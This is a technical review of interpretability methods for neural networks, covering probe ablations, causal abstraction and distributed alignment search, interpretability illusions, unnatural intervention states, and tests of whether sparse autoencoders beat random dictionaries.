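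In Chameleon-7B, decoding and causal effect do peak at the same layer, but nobody could have predicted the causal peak from the probe's accuracy, because decoding along the direction was nearly perfect over much of the first half of the network, and a probe with access to the whole activation was perfect at all 32 layers. It is also unclear what information the direction carries. On navigation prompts alone, it predicted poorly where the route ended, although other directions at the same layer contained that information.

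### The wrong layer or the wrong direction

If ablating the direction doesn't change the model's output, the model may not use the concept at all. The probe may be decoding the concept from a correlated quantity that the model doesn't use, like the first number in the activation (3c, c). But there are other explanations, some of which are easy to test in these models.

The effect of ablating a direction depends on the layer. Ablating Chameleon-7B's direction at layer 20 instead of layer 5 had no detectable effect on navigation. A researcher who had tried only layer 20 might have concluded that the network did not use the direction.

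A poor estimate of the direction can produce the same mistake. In the larger Chameleon-30B, Zhang and colleagues first estimated the direction from the embedding table or from artificial sequences of image tokens, and found no selective effect in 19 combinations of layers and strengths. They then ran real images through the model alongside text and recomputed the direction at each layer. Ablating the new direction in the middle layers cut navigation accuracy from 57.6 to 24.0 per cent and left accuracy on the logic task almost unchanged at 55.2 per cent. The new direction was nearly at right angles to the one from the embedding table.

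A researcher wouldn't necessarily notice such errors from a probe's accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues trained another kind of truth probe, a logistic regression, with different penalties on large weights. Its accuracy on the training data was always between 98 and 100 per cent, but the features with the largest weights changed greatly. Of the features that were in the top 30 for either of the two most different settings, only 7 per cent were in the top 30 for both. An ablation based on one of these probes might fail where one based on another succeeds.

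### Concepts that affect other outputs

A model may also use a concept for something the experimenter did not measure. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform...". The model may predict "removed", a sensible next word, while also representing the quotation as toxic.

Researchers trained probes for toxicity and three other concepts on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They then used transcoders to trace which features contributed to a probe's reading and which contributed to the next word. In Gemma, ablating the features that mattered only for the toxicity probe lowered its average reading from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Ablating the features that mattered only for the next word changed it every time but left the probe's reading nearly unchanged, at 101.8.

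Part of this separation results from choosing features that influence one target and not the other. The separation was also weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the probe's features changed the next word on 25 per cent of prompts.

The toxicity result is good evidence that these features had little effect on the model's next word, but not that the model never uses them. Recognising a toxic message might affect a word several sentences later, or whether the model agrees to repeat the message. To test this, researchers could ablate the same features and ask the model whether the message was offensive.

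### How much a null result rules out

A failed intervention sets an upper limit on the effect that the tested direction could have, at the layers and positions tested, on the output measured. When the sample is small, that limit is high. If ablating the probe's direction in Minerva restored 11 per cent of answers on average, the chance of seeing none restored in 25 independent trials would still be about 5 per cent, because 0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05.

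A null result is more informative when a similar intervention succeeds under the same conditions. In Minerva, ablating the false word's direction in layers 19 to 29 can restore an answer, so a null result in those layers can't be explained simply by changes there having no effect on answers. In Gemma 3 4B, steering barely changed even the model's labels for the outcomes, so the failure to change its bets is harder to interpret.

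Researchers can guard against backup copies by removing more directions. Canby and colleagues (2025), cited by Tiwari and colleagues, argue that an intervention should be complete, removing all of the target information, and selective, leaving other information alone. These aims can conflict. When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 directions from BAGEL's understanding pathway, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 points on control tasks. They had found no selective effect when removing one direction, and after removing 16 they could not separate the loss of spatial information from general damage.

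## Whether an intervention shows the network's own computation

Swapping part of an activation can change the network's answer as expected even if the network does not normally compute its answer through that part. The swap may create a state that no input produces, and the answer may then change through computations the network does not normally use. This risk is greater when researchers train an algorithm to find whichever part changes the answer most.

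### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers often test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm by swapping activations between runs on different inputs. These tests are based on a theory called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for interpretability research. Other researchers have applied it to weather patterns and human brains.

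Take the task from the small network with four inputs, where the answer depends on whether two comparisons agree. A simple algorithm for it has three steps:

- B₁ is true if x₁ equals x₂;
- B₂ is true if x₃ equals x₄;
- the answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ have the same value.

For this algorithm to be an abstraction of the network, Geiger and colleagues require a map τ that translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω that translates interventions. These must satisfy

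$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big),$$

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is any intervention that ω can translate. Intervening on the network and translating the result must therefore give the same values as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

In the small network, the neurons h₁ and h₂ together stand for B₁. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". On (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differs, and h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 0. If we copy these two values into the run on (1, 1, 0, 0), B₁ should become false while B₂ stays true, so the algorithm predicts "no". The network does then answer "no". *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

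Geiger and colleagues argue that mappings of this kind make computational explanations true, because an algorithm that passes every swap test correctly describes what would happen if one of its variables had a different value.

### Learning which part to swap

In a trained network, researchers rarely know where to look for B₁. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, learns which subspace to swap. If the columns of a matrix P are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace, the swap is

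$$h' = h + PP^{\top}(h^{*}-h),$$

where h is the original activation and h* is the activation from the other input. For one direction v, this is the same swap that one could make along a probe's direction, but researchers choose v differently. DAS starts with an arbitrary direction, performs many swaps, and adjusts v to make the algorithm's predicted answer more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed, and researchers measure the accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

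Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work that applied DAS to a network trained to compare pairs of objects. No set of neurons in the hidden layer matched the algorithm's variables, but rotating the layer's activation space revealed subspaces that did. This favours directions over neurons as the units in that network, if the successful swaps reflect how the network normally works.

### Swapping along an idle direction

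Suppose that two inputs produce the activations (0, 0) and (2, 0), and that the output is simply the second number. The inputs differ only in a number that the output ignores. We run the first input and swap in all or part of the second activation:

| Part swapped | New activation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Along (1, −1)/√2 | (1, −1) | −1 |

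Swapping along either diagonal has an effect, but swapping the whole activation does not. The difference between the activations, (2, 0), has a dot product of √2 with (1, 1)/√2, so the swap along that diagonal adds √2 times that vector, which is (1, 1). This adds half the difference in the first number to the second number. The swap along the other diagonal subtracts the same amount from the second number, so the two changes to it cancel if we do both swaps.

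Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They describe the first number as *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second as *dormant*, because it could affect the output but doesn't vary with the input. A direction that combines them seems to meet both requirements for a representation of the concept, although neither number meets both on its own.

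Their example is a network that copies its input x to the output. It turns x into the activation (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the activation's second number plus its third. If we run the network on 1 but replace the activation's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from a run on 5, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the direction carried the signal, but on ordinary inputs the second number is always zero and the signal travels through the third.

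### The order of two names

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The model nearly always gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word. Earlier research had found that some attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes little.

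They used DAS to look for a direction that encoded the order of the names, first among that block's neurons and then in the residual stream after layer 8. They scored each swap by how much it reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds. A score of 100 per cent means the average preference fell to zero, and a negative score means the preference became stronger.

| Part swapped | Neurons of the MLP block | Residual stream |
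|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP block's output weights turn 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect the block's output. Removing the learned direction's component in those dimensions eliminates most of the direction's effect. For the direction learned in the residual stream, removing the component that doesn't affect the main name-copying heads makes little difference. This direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept the residual stream direction and reject the MLP direction.

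They also replaced the MLP block's weights with random ones and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. A random block has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction is no evidence that the original block had learned anything about them. They argue that such a direction should exist in almost any MLP block that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The same mechanism may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers where the model does not seem to store it.

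### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, dispute both the evidence and the word "illusion". The swap in the MLP block changed the model's answer on only 4.2 per cent of pairs, which they would count as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also criticise the score based on log odds, because a swap that barely changes the probabilities can still score about 50 per cent, for example by lowering the correct name's probability from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent.

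In GPT-2 the score reflects a larger change. The model's average odds in favour of the correct name are about 33 to 1, and reducing the log odds by 46.7 per cent would lower them to between 6 and 7 to 1. The correct name would still be the model's answer, but Makelov and colleagues reply that several components may share a signal, so a component that shifts the odds this much still matters.

Wu and colleagues' most technical objection is that the test can reject a good direction. In the copying network, the direction (0, 0, 1) picks out the number that normally carries the signal. Replacing that number in a run on input 1 with its value from a run on input 5 gives the right output, 5. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and using that part alone gives only 1.8, so the test makes the good direction look illusory.

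The result depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length one before swapping, as Makelov and colleagues do. A swap along the rescaled vector, (0, 0.89, 0.45), gives 5 again, although Wu and colleagues say rescaling makes the problem worse. The illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, leaves the same rescaled vector, so it also passes. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, where the output is a single number. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs.

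The last disagreement is about interpretation. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as discoveries about a network's latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP block might contain two real signals that always cancel, and that a swap might separate them, but they think this is unlikely because exact cancellation would have to be common in blocks that seem to play no part in the task.

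If two signals always cancel, later layers receive only their sum, which contains no information about the order of the names. Those layers therefore use neither signal as a variable on ordinary inputs. The swap shows something the network could do, which matters to anyone who wants to control it, but it does not show that the network determines the order of the names through this direction.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

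Comparing a learned direction with the whole activation is useful well beyond this case. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) begins with a puzzling result from a study of sentiment by Tigges and colleagues (2024). In one model, swapping a single learned direction at every position of a layer scored 109.8 per cent, while swapping the layer's whole state, which includes that direction, scored exactly 100 per cent.

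Let Δ = h* − h be the difference between two activations, and let w be the gradient, which gives the change in output per unit of movement in each coordinate. A swap along d moves the activation by (d · Δ)d, so to first order (treating later layers as linear) its effect on the output is

$$e(d)=(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

Now take a complete set of perpendicular directions d₁, …, dₙ. Adding up their effects gives

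$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(w\cdot d_j)(d_j\cdot\Delta)=w\cdot\Delta,$$

because a dot product is the sum of products of coordinates, whichever perpendicular axes one uses. The right-hand side is the effect of swapping the whole activation. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also prove that the largest effect of any single direction, for one pair of inputs, is

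$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta+\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big).$$

When w and Δ are not parallel, the best direction bisects the angle between them. If w = (0, 1) and Δ = (2, 0), the whole of Δ has no effect, but the direction (1, 1)/√2 has the maximum effect, 1.

For the earlier activation (3c, c), where the next layer reads only the second number, changing c from 0 to 1 gives Δ = (3, 1). By the formula, swapping along either (3, 1) or (0, 1), scaled to length one, changes what the next layer receives by exactly 1, the same as swapping the whole activation. Swapping along roughly (0.58, 0.81) changes it by 2.08, and swapping along the perpendicular direction changes it by −1.08. A search for the largest effect would therefore choose roughly (0.58, 0.81), even though the concept moves the activation along (3, 1) and the next layer reads along (0, 1).

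### Changing only the objective

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired answer. This loss keeps falling as the answer becomes more probable, so training rewards a direction for having more effect than the whole activation. A squared error between the direction's effect and a fixed target penalises overshooting as well as undershooting.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with squared error on 90 tasks and fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, starting from the same initial directions. At the last state before the output, swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. They found that a single direction could exceed this effect in 1,124 cases. The direction learned with cross-entropy did so in 1,096 of them, and its median effect was between 1.64 and 3 times that of the full swap,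 depending on the model. With squared error, the effect was a median of 3 per cent from the target. The network and the inputs were the same, so most of the excess came from the objective.

Such excesses were also common in earlier layers. In six smaller models, swapping the cross-entropy direction had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and position in the sentence. In a film review containing the word "cherished", swapping the model's whole state at that word in layer 10 produced about 10 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole input, while swapping one learned direction there produced 86 per cent. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers held the later attention weights fixed, because swapping the direction had increased the last word's attention to "cherished".

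Some of the learned directions changed the output, usually only slightly, at places where the whole state had no significant positive effect. Someone mapping the model from these effects alone could conclude that it processes sentiment in places it doesn't normally use.

The 109.8 per cent result is a less secure example than it appears. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 85 to 137.4. The original code also trained the direction at one word but tested it at every position, so training did not directly reward the effect that the score measured.

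### Using the whole state as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

- Measure the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and take whichever matters more.
- Divide the learned effect by this reference, and do not count any excess as stronger evidence about that place.
- If the reference shows no positive effect, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

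They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed, to see whether its effect depends on changing where the model attends.

Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation is a sensible check that takes little compute. It would have caught the direction in GPT-2's MLP block, which had an effect of 46.7 per cent, against −8 per cent for the whole activation. But the check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is right. It would also flag the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept, which had an effect of 140.7 per cent, against 123.6 per cent for the whole state. And it would miss the illusory direction in their copying network, which has the same effect as the whole activation. A direction that passes still needs other evidence, such as agreement with the weights that read it.

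### Maps that do the computation themselves

DAS normally looks for linear subspaces, but causal abstraction does not require linearity. One could transform the activation with any invertible function, swap part of the result, and transform it back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this freedom makes the test almost uninformative.

A circuit described by Geiger and colleagues shows how. It solves the task with two comparisons, but computes the answer directly and never uses the first comparison. Write b₁ and b₂ for the results of the comparisons, each 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so that the answer is their product. The circuit stores the pair

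$$(b_1,\; b_1b_2),$$

and its output is simply the second number. The first number is an unused by-product.

Applying the function that turns (p, q) into (p, pq) gives (b₁, b₂), because b₁ times itself is 1. We replace b₁ with b₁* from another input and apply the function again, which gives (b₁*, b₁*b₂). The output is b₁*b₂, as the algorithm predicts. The function does the multiplication, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent even though the circuit never reads b₁. No swap along a single direction could get every case right here.

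Sutter and colleagues prove a general version of this. Any algorithm is an abstraction of any network under the following conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no two inputs give the same activation at any layer;
- some activation at each layer can produce every possible output;
- the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit its layers;
- the network solves the task.

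The second condition means that each activation comes from only one input. A sufficiently complicated function can therefore compute the algorithm's variables from the activation. Under the third condition, the function can also output an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm gives.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because the method also worked on networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the same kind of sentence about two names. With a flexible map, they reached 100 per cent accuracy on new examples even when the models' weights were random. A model with random weights has not learned to choose between names, so the map must have supplied that part of the computation.

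Linear maps gave more informative results. In the largest model, their accuracy approached 100 per cent only late in training, as the model learned the task. In a small network that compares pairs, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first. Flexible maps, however, worked nearly perfectly in every layer for two of the three algorithms tested. A claim about where a network represents a variable can therefore depend on which maps the researcher allows.

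Restricting DAS to linear maps assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. This assumption is somewhat justified because later layers begin by taking dot products. But a search limited to linear subspaces cannot show whether the network also uses other codes, and it would miss the onion-like codes of small recurrent networks. If the search fails, the variable may be absent or encoded nonlinearly. The restriction also doesn't prevent inflated effects, since intervening on a single direction can produce them.

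Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem without giving up causal abstraction. They say that a network implements an algorithm under a complicated map in the minimal sense that the map shows how to control the network, but that this may explain very little. A good explanation should also predict behaviour in new situations. If a child really uses the algorithm above to compare pairs, we can expect the child to succeed with arrows after seeing only shapes and faces.

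Predicting behaviour in new situations is a better standard than accuracy on more examples of the same kind, which the random language models also achieved. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in models and found that these variables helped predict behaviour on altered versions of a task. That result is hard to explain if the map, rather than the network, performs the computation. Under this standard, however, what counts as a unit of computation depends partly on which new situations researchers want to predict.

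### States that no input produces

Swapping part of one activation into another may create an activation that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple example. Suppose all the natural activations for some class lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Among the shapes they consider, only a box aligned with the axes avoids this problem for every swap.

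They found such shifts in practice with DAS, with swaps along the difference between two averages, and with activations replaced by a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. Some published experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15, which could move an activation even further from the model's normal activations.

An unnatural state doesn't always invalidate an experiment. In the copying network, natural activations have the form (x, 0, x). Suppose the network runs on 1, and the activation's component along one direction is replaced with its value from a run on 5. Using the good direction, (0, 0, 1), gives (1, 0, 5), and using the illusory one gives (3, 2, 1). No input produces either state, but both give the correct output, 5. The state (1, 0, 5) differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in its first number, which doesn't affect the output. Grant and colleagues call such differences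 *harmless*. The state (3, 2, 1) produces the correct output through its second number, which is normally zero. They call this kind of difference *pernicious*.

Whether a difference is harmless depends on the claim being tested. If later layers use only the sign of a value, an unusually large value does not affect a claim about the final answer, but it could affect a claim about how an intermediate layer reaches that answer. A swap can also give the expected answer while changing what the network would do in other contexts, and researchers who check only for the expected answer won't notice.

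Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural activations to DAS's training. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. The penalty should make hidden routes less likely, but it can't rule them out. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a swap along one direction can still open such a route, even though it never moves an activation further than swapping the whole activation would. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a more basic difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

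Brains also produce some patterns of activity easily and others rarely. Sadtler and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, studied this with monkeys that moved a cursor through a brain–computer interface. The interface recorded dozens of nerve cells in motor cortex and converted their activity into cursor movements. The researchers identified the low-dimensional space that contained most of the cells' shared variation, then changed the conversion so that the monkeys had to relearn to control the cursor.

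Suppose the activity of two cells always rises and falls together. If the cursor's speed depends on their sum, the monkey can adapt to a reversed sign by producing familiar patterns at different times. If the speed depends on the *difference* between them, the monkey needs a pattern in which one rises without the other. Sadtler and colleagues made both kinds of change, in many more dimensions. Within a session, the monkeys could readily learn the changes that existing patterns could satisfy, but had much more difficulty with those that required activity outside the usual space.

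An experimenter can calculate the value along any direction in the space of firing rates, but the animal can't readily vary its activity along all of them. The experiment tested which patterns monkeys could learn to produce, not how the rest of the brain would respond to an unfamiliar one imposed from outside. Electrical stimulation may impose such a pattern, because the current drives neighbouring cells together whether or not they normally fire together. The resulting behaviour shows what later areas can do with that pattern, but is weaker evidence of what they do with the patterns the brain normally produces.

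## Whether learned dictionaries find more than random directions do

Probes and learned swaps start from a concept that a researcher has chosen, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on activations alone. Training produces a dictionary of directions, which many researchers have treated as the network's units of computation. If they are right, a trained dictionary should do much better than one with random directions, but in several recent comparisons the difference was small.

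### How training produces a dictionary

An SAE is a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reproduce the activations it receives. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the standard form as

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Uh+b),\qquad \hat h=Dz+c.$$

The *encoder* takes the dot product of the activation h with each row of U, adds an offset, and replaces negative results with zero. The results, z, are the SAE's *latents*. The *decoder* multiplies each latent by its own column of D, a vector of length one, then sums these products and adds an offset c. The columns of D are the dictionary. Each latent therefore has one direction that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the reconstruction.

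There are usually many more latents than dimensions, so an SAE could reproduce activations in countless ways. To favour solutions with few active latents, training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i,$$

where λ sets the price of activity. This penalty has a side effect. If the right answer is a single latent with strength 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, so the SAE underestimates the strength. Newer designs control how many latents are active instead. TopK keeps the k largest for each activation, BatchTopK fixes the average number over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

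Researchers took the dictionary to be the network's own list of features because superposition predicts that an activation is the sum of a few vectors from a long list. Many latents also had clear meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The dictionaries soon grew to millions of latents. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4, and Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million, of which about 12 million were ever active. When Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, the researchers warned that having 30 million latents would not prove that there were 30 million features.

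A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if their vectors are v₁ and v₂ and their strengths are always equal, the data contain only multiples of v₁ + v₂, and one latent reproduces these perfectly.

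### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data because nobody knows a language model's true features. They drew 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions to serve as the true features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct number of latents and the correct average number active, and compared each true feature with the closest column of each SAE's dictionary.

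When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any column.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent. They recovered almost only the most common ones. This is less of a failure than it sounds, because the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activations. But the missing features may be the ones that matter to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

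The artificial data are also more crowded than a network with linear readouts could tolerate. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1, so 20 active features shift the reading of another feature by about 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45. Hundreds of inactive features would then appear at least half as strong as an active one. A real network that reads its features with dot products must keep them further apart or use fewer at once, which might make them easier to recover. But TopK's near-perfect score in the first version shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features, so crowding alone can't explain the other designs' lower scores.

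### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines that start from random values:

- a *frozen decoder*, whose dictionary never changes;
- a *soft-frozen decoder*, whose dictionary columns must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions;
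- a *frozen encoder*, whose reading directions never change.

They used several standard measures. For interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each latent, and a second model used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the latent. For probing, they tried to classify a concept, such as a person's profession, from a single latent. For editing, they copied selected latents from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language.

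The best baselines came close to the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these scores don't all belong to the same baseline. For the BatchTopK design with about 160 active latents, averages over three training runs were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
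| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The good probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the good editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The editing score averages two measures, whether the target attribute changed and whether the others stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so the fully random dictionary's 0.55 is poor.

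The frozen decoder's probing score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because probing and interpretability depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and this baseline's encoder was trained. The frozen encoder is the better test because its reading directions are random. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas the average for the trained SAE was 0.90.

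Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison at layer 19 and in Llama-3-8B. The trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so "match" is too strong a word for these results. The editing scores outside layer 12 are hard to use, because trained and random versions both scored between 0.48 and 0.54, about what an edit with no effect would get. The gaps between trained and random versions are still very small for measures that researchers have used to show that SAEs discover a network's features.

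### What a cosine of 0.8 allows

The soft-frozen baseline is the most successful of the three, and also the least random. A dictionary column d that starts at a random direction r can move as far as

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

where u is any direction of length one at right angles to r. Training chooses u. If u is close to a true feature, d has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, roughly thirty times what is typical for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions.

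A column can match a feature exactly only if its random starting direction already has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any column meeting this condition for a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Individual columns therefore can't equal the features, but several columns together may approximate one. Suppose ten latents each combine the same direction u with an unrelated random starting direction. When they are added up, the u parts reinforce each other and the random parts mostly cancel, so the sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with u. An SAE that can use 160 latents at once can combine some of them in this way.

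If the learned part matters, performance should fall as the constraint tightens. For editing, it does:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest possible learned part | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

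The frozen dictionary in the last row starts from uniformly random directions, like the soft-frozen ones, whereas the earlier table used a version that accounts for the spread of real activations. Even a small learned part recovers most of the editing score, and without it the dictionary loses most of its advantage over an edit that does nothing. Probing scores barely change under the constraint, as expected for a measure that depends on the encoder.

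*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) compared the dictionaries by ablating single latents and measuring how much the model's next-word probabilities changed for a given size of change in the activations. Latents from a freely trained SAE had 2.1 times the effect of latents from an untrained one, but only 1.19 times the effect of latents from a soft-frozen one. The freely trained SAE's dictionary columns had moved far from their starting points, with a median cosine similarity of 0.23 to them. Training therefore finds directions that affect the model's output more, but most of the gain is available without moving the dictionary very far.

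### Dictionaries for untrained transformers

Another test randomises the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

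A language model described each latent and then judged whether highlighted words in a passage activated it. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. Someone who saw only these numbers could wrongly conclude that an SAE trained on a random transformer had revealed something the transformer had learned.

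A random network can produce these results because its activations still carry information about the input words. If "Paris" always enters as the same vector, the activations after several random layers will still tend to have a recognisable pattern for it. A latent for that pattern can be described perfectly as "the word Paris", so it scores well.

Heap and colleagues show why random weights need not destroy this kind of structure. Suppose the input is x = Vs, where the columns of V are feature vectors and only a few entries of s differ from zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

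$$Wx=(WV)\,s.$$

The directions change, but the sparse strengths s stay the same, so an SAE may be able to recover those strengths. In experiments with toy data and word vectors, passing the inputs through a small random network even seemed to make them more suitable for sparse reconstruction. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result comes from the random network preserving structure in the text and how much from it adding structure.

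They did find a difference in what the latents represent. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its activity over different words, which is low if the latent responds to one word and high if it responds to many. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there stood for more abstract concepts. In random models, it did not rise, and the latents generally still responded to only one or a few words.

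The similarity may also depend on the subject matter. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Many concepts in language have their own rare word, so a random network can pass them on from its input almost unchanged. A knight fork, by contrast, is a relation between several pieces that no single move in the record represents.

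### What similar scores can mean

As both groups acknowledge, neither study shows that SAEs learn nothing about a network's own features. Heap and colleagues' results are what we would expect if much of the structure came from the text. Korznikov and colleagues' results stem more from measures that give high scores for the wrong things and from baselines that still learn a good deal.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives direct evidence that the measures are weak. Repeating the standard single-latent probing test on one unchanged SAE gave slightly different scores each time, and Chanin estimates that scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The gap of 0.03 between trained and frozen SAEs is smaller than that, though it is somewhat more trustworthy because it is averaged over three runs. A version of the test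 with 113 datasets instead of 5 could detect differences as small as 0.004.

On artificial data with known features, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary on a common measure of whether ablating latents can remove a bias from a classifier. Probing was a better measure, but its scores came close to the maximum too early. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE was over 99 per cent accurate at identifying the features it should have learned, even though the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was only 0.56 to 0.79.

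Researchers can reproduce some SAE results without a trained SAE. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect that a model had been fine-tuned. When random directions replaced the trained encoder, the signal was still about 16 standard deviations from the variation between training runs. The paper tested only one random dictionary, but that is enough to show that the detection isn't evidence of anything special about the trained latents. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary from a model's unembedding matrix without any training, and it kept 92 to 100 per cent of an SAE's above-chance accuracy at classifying documents. That dictionary isn't random, since it comes from the model's weights, but the result shows that little of the score depends on SAE training.

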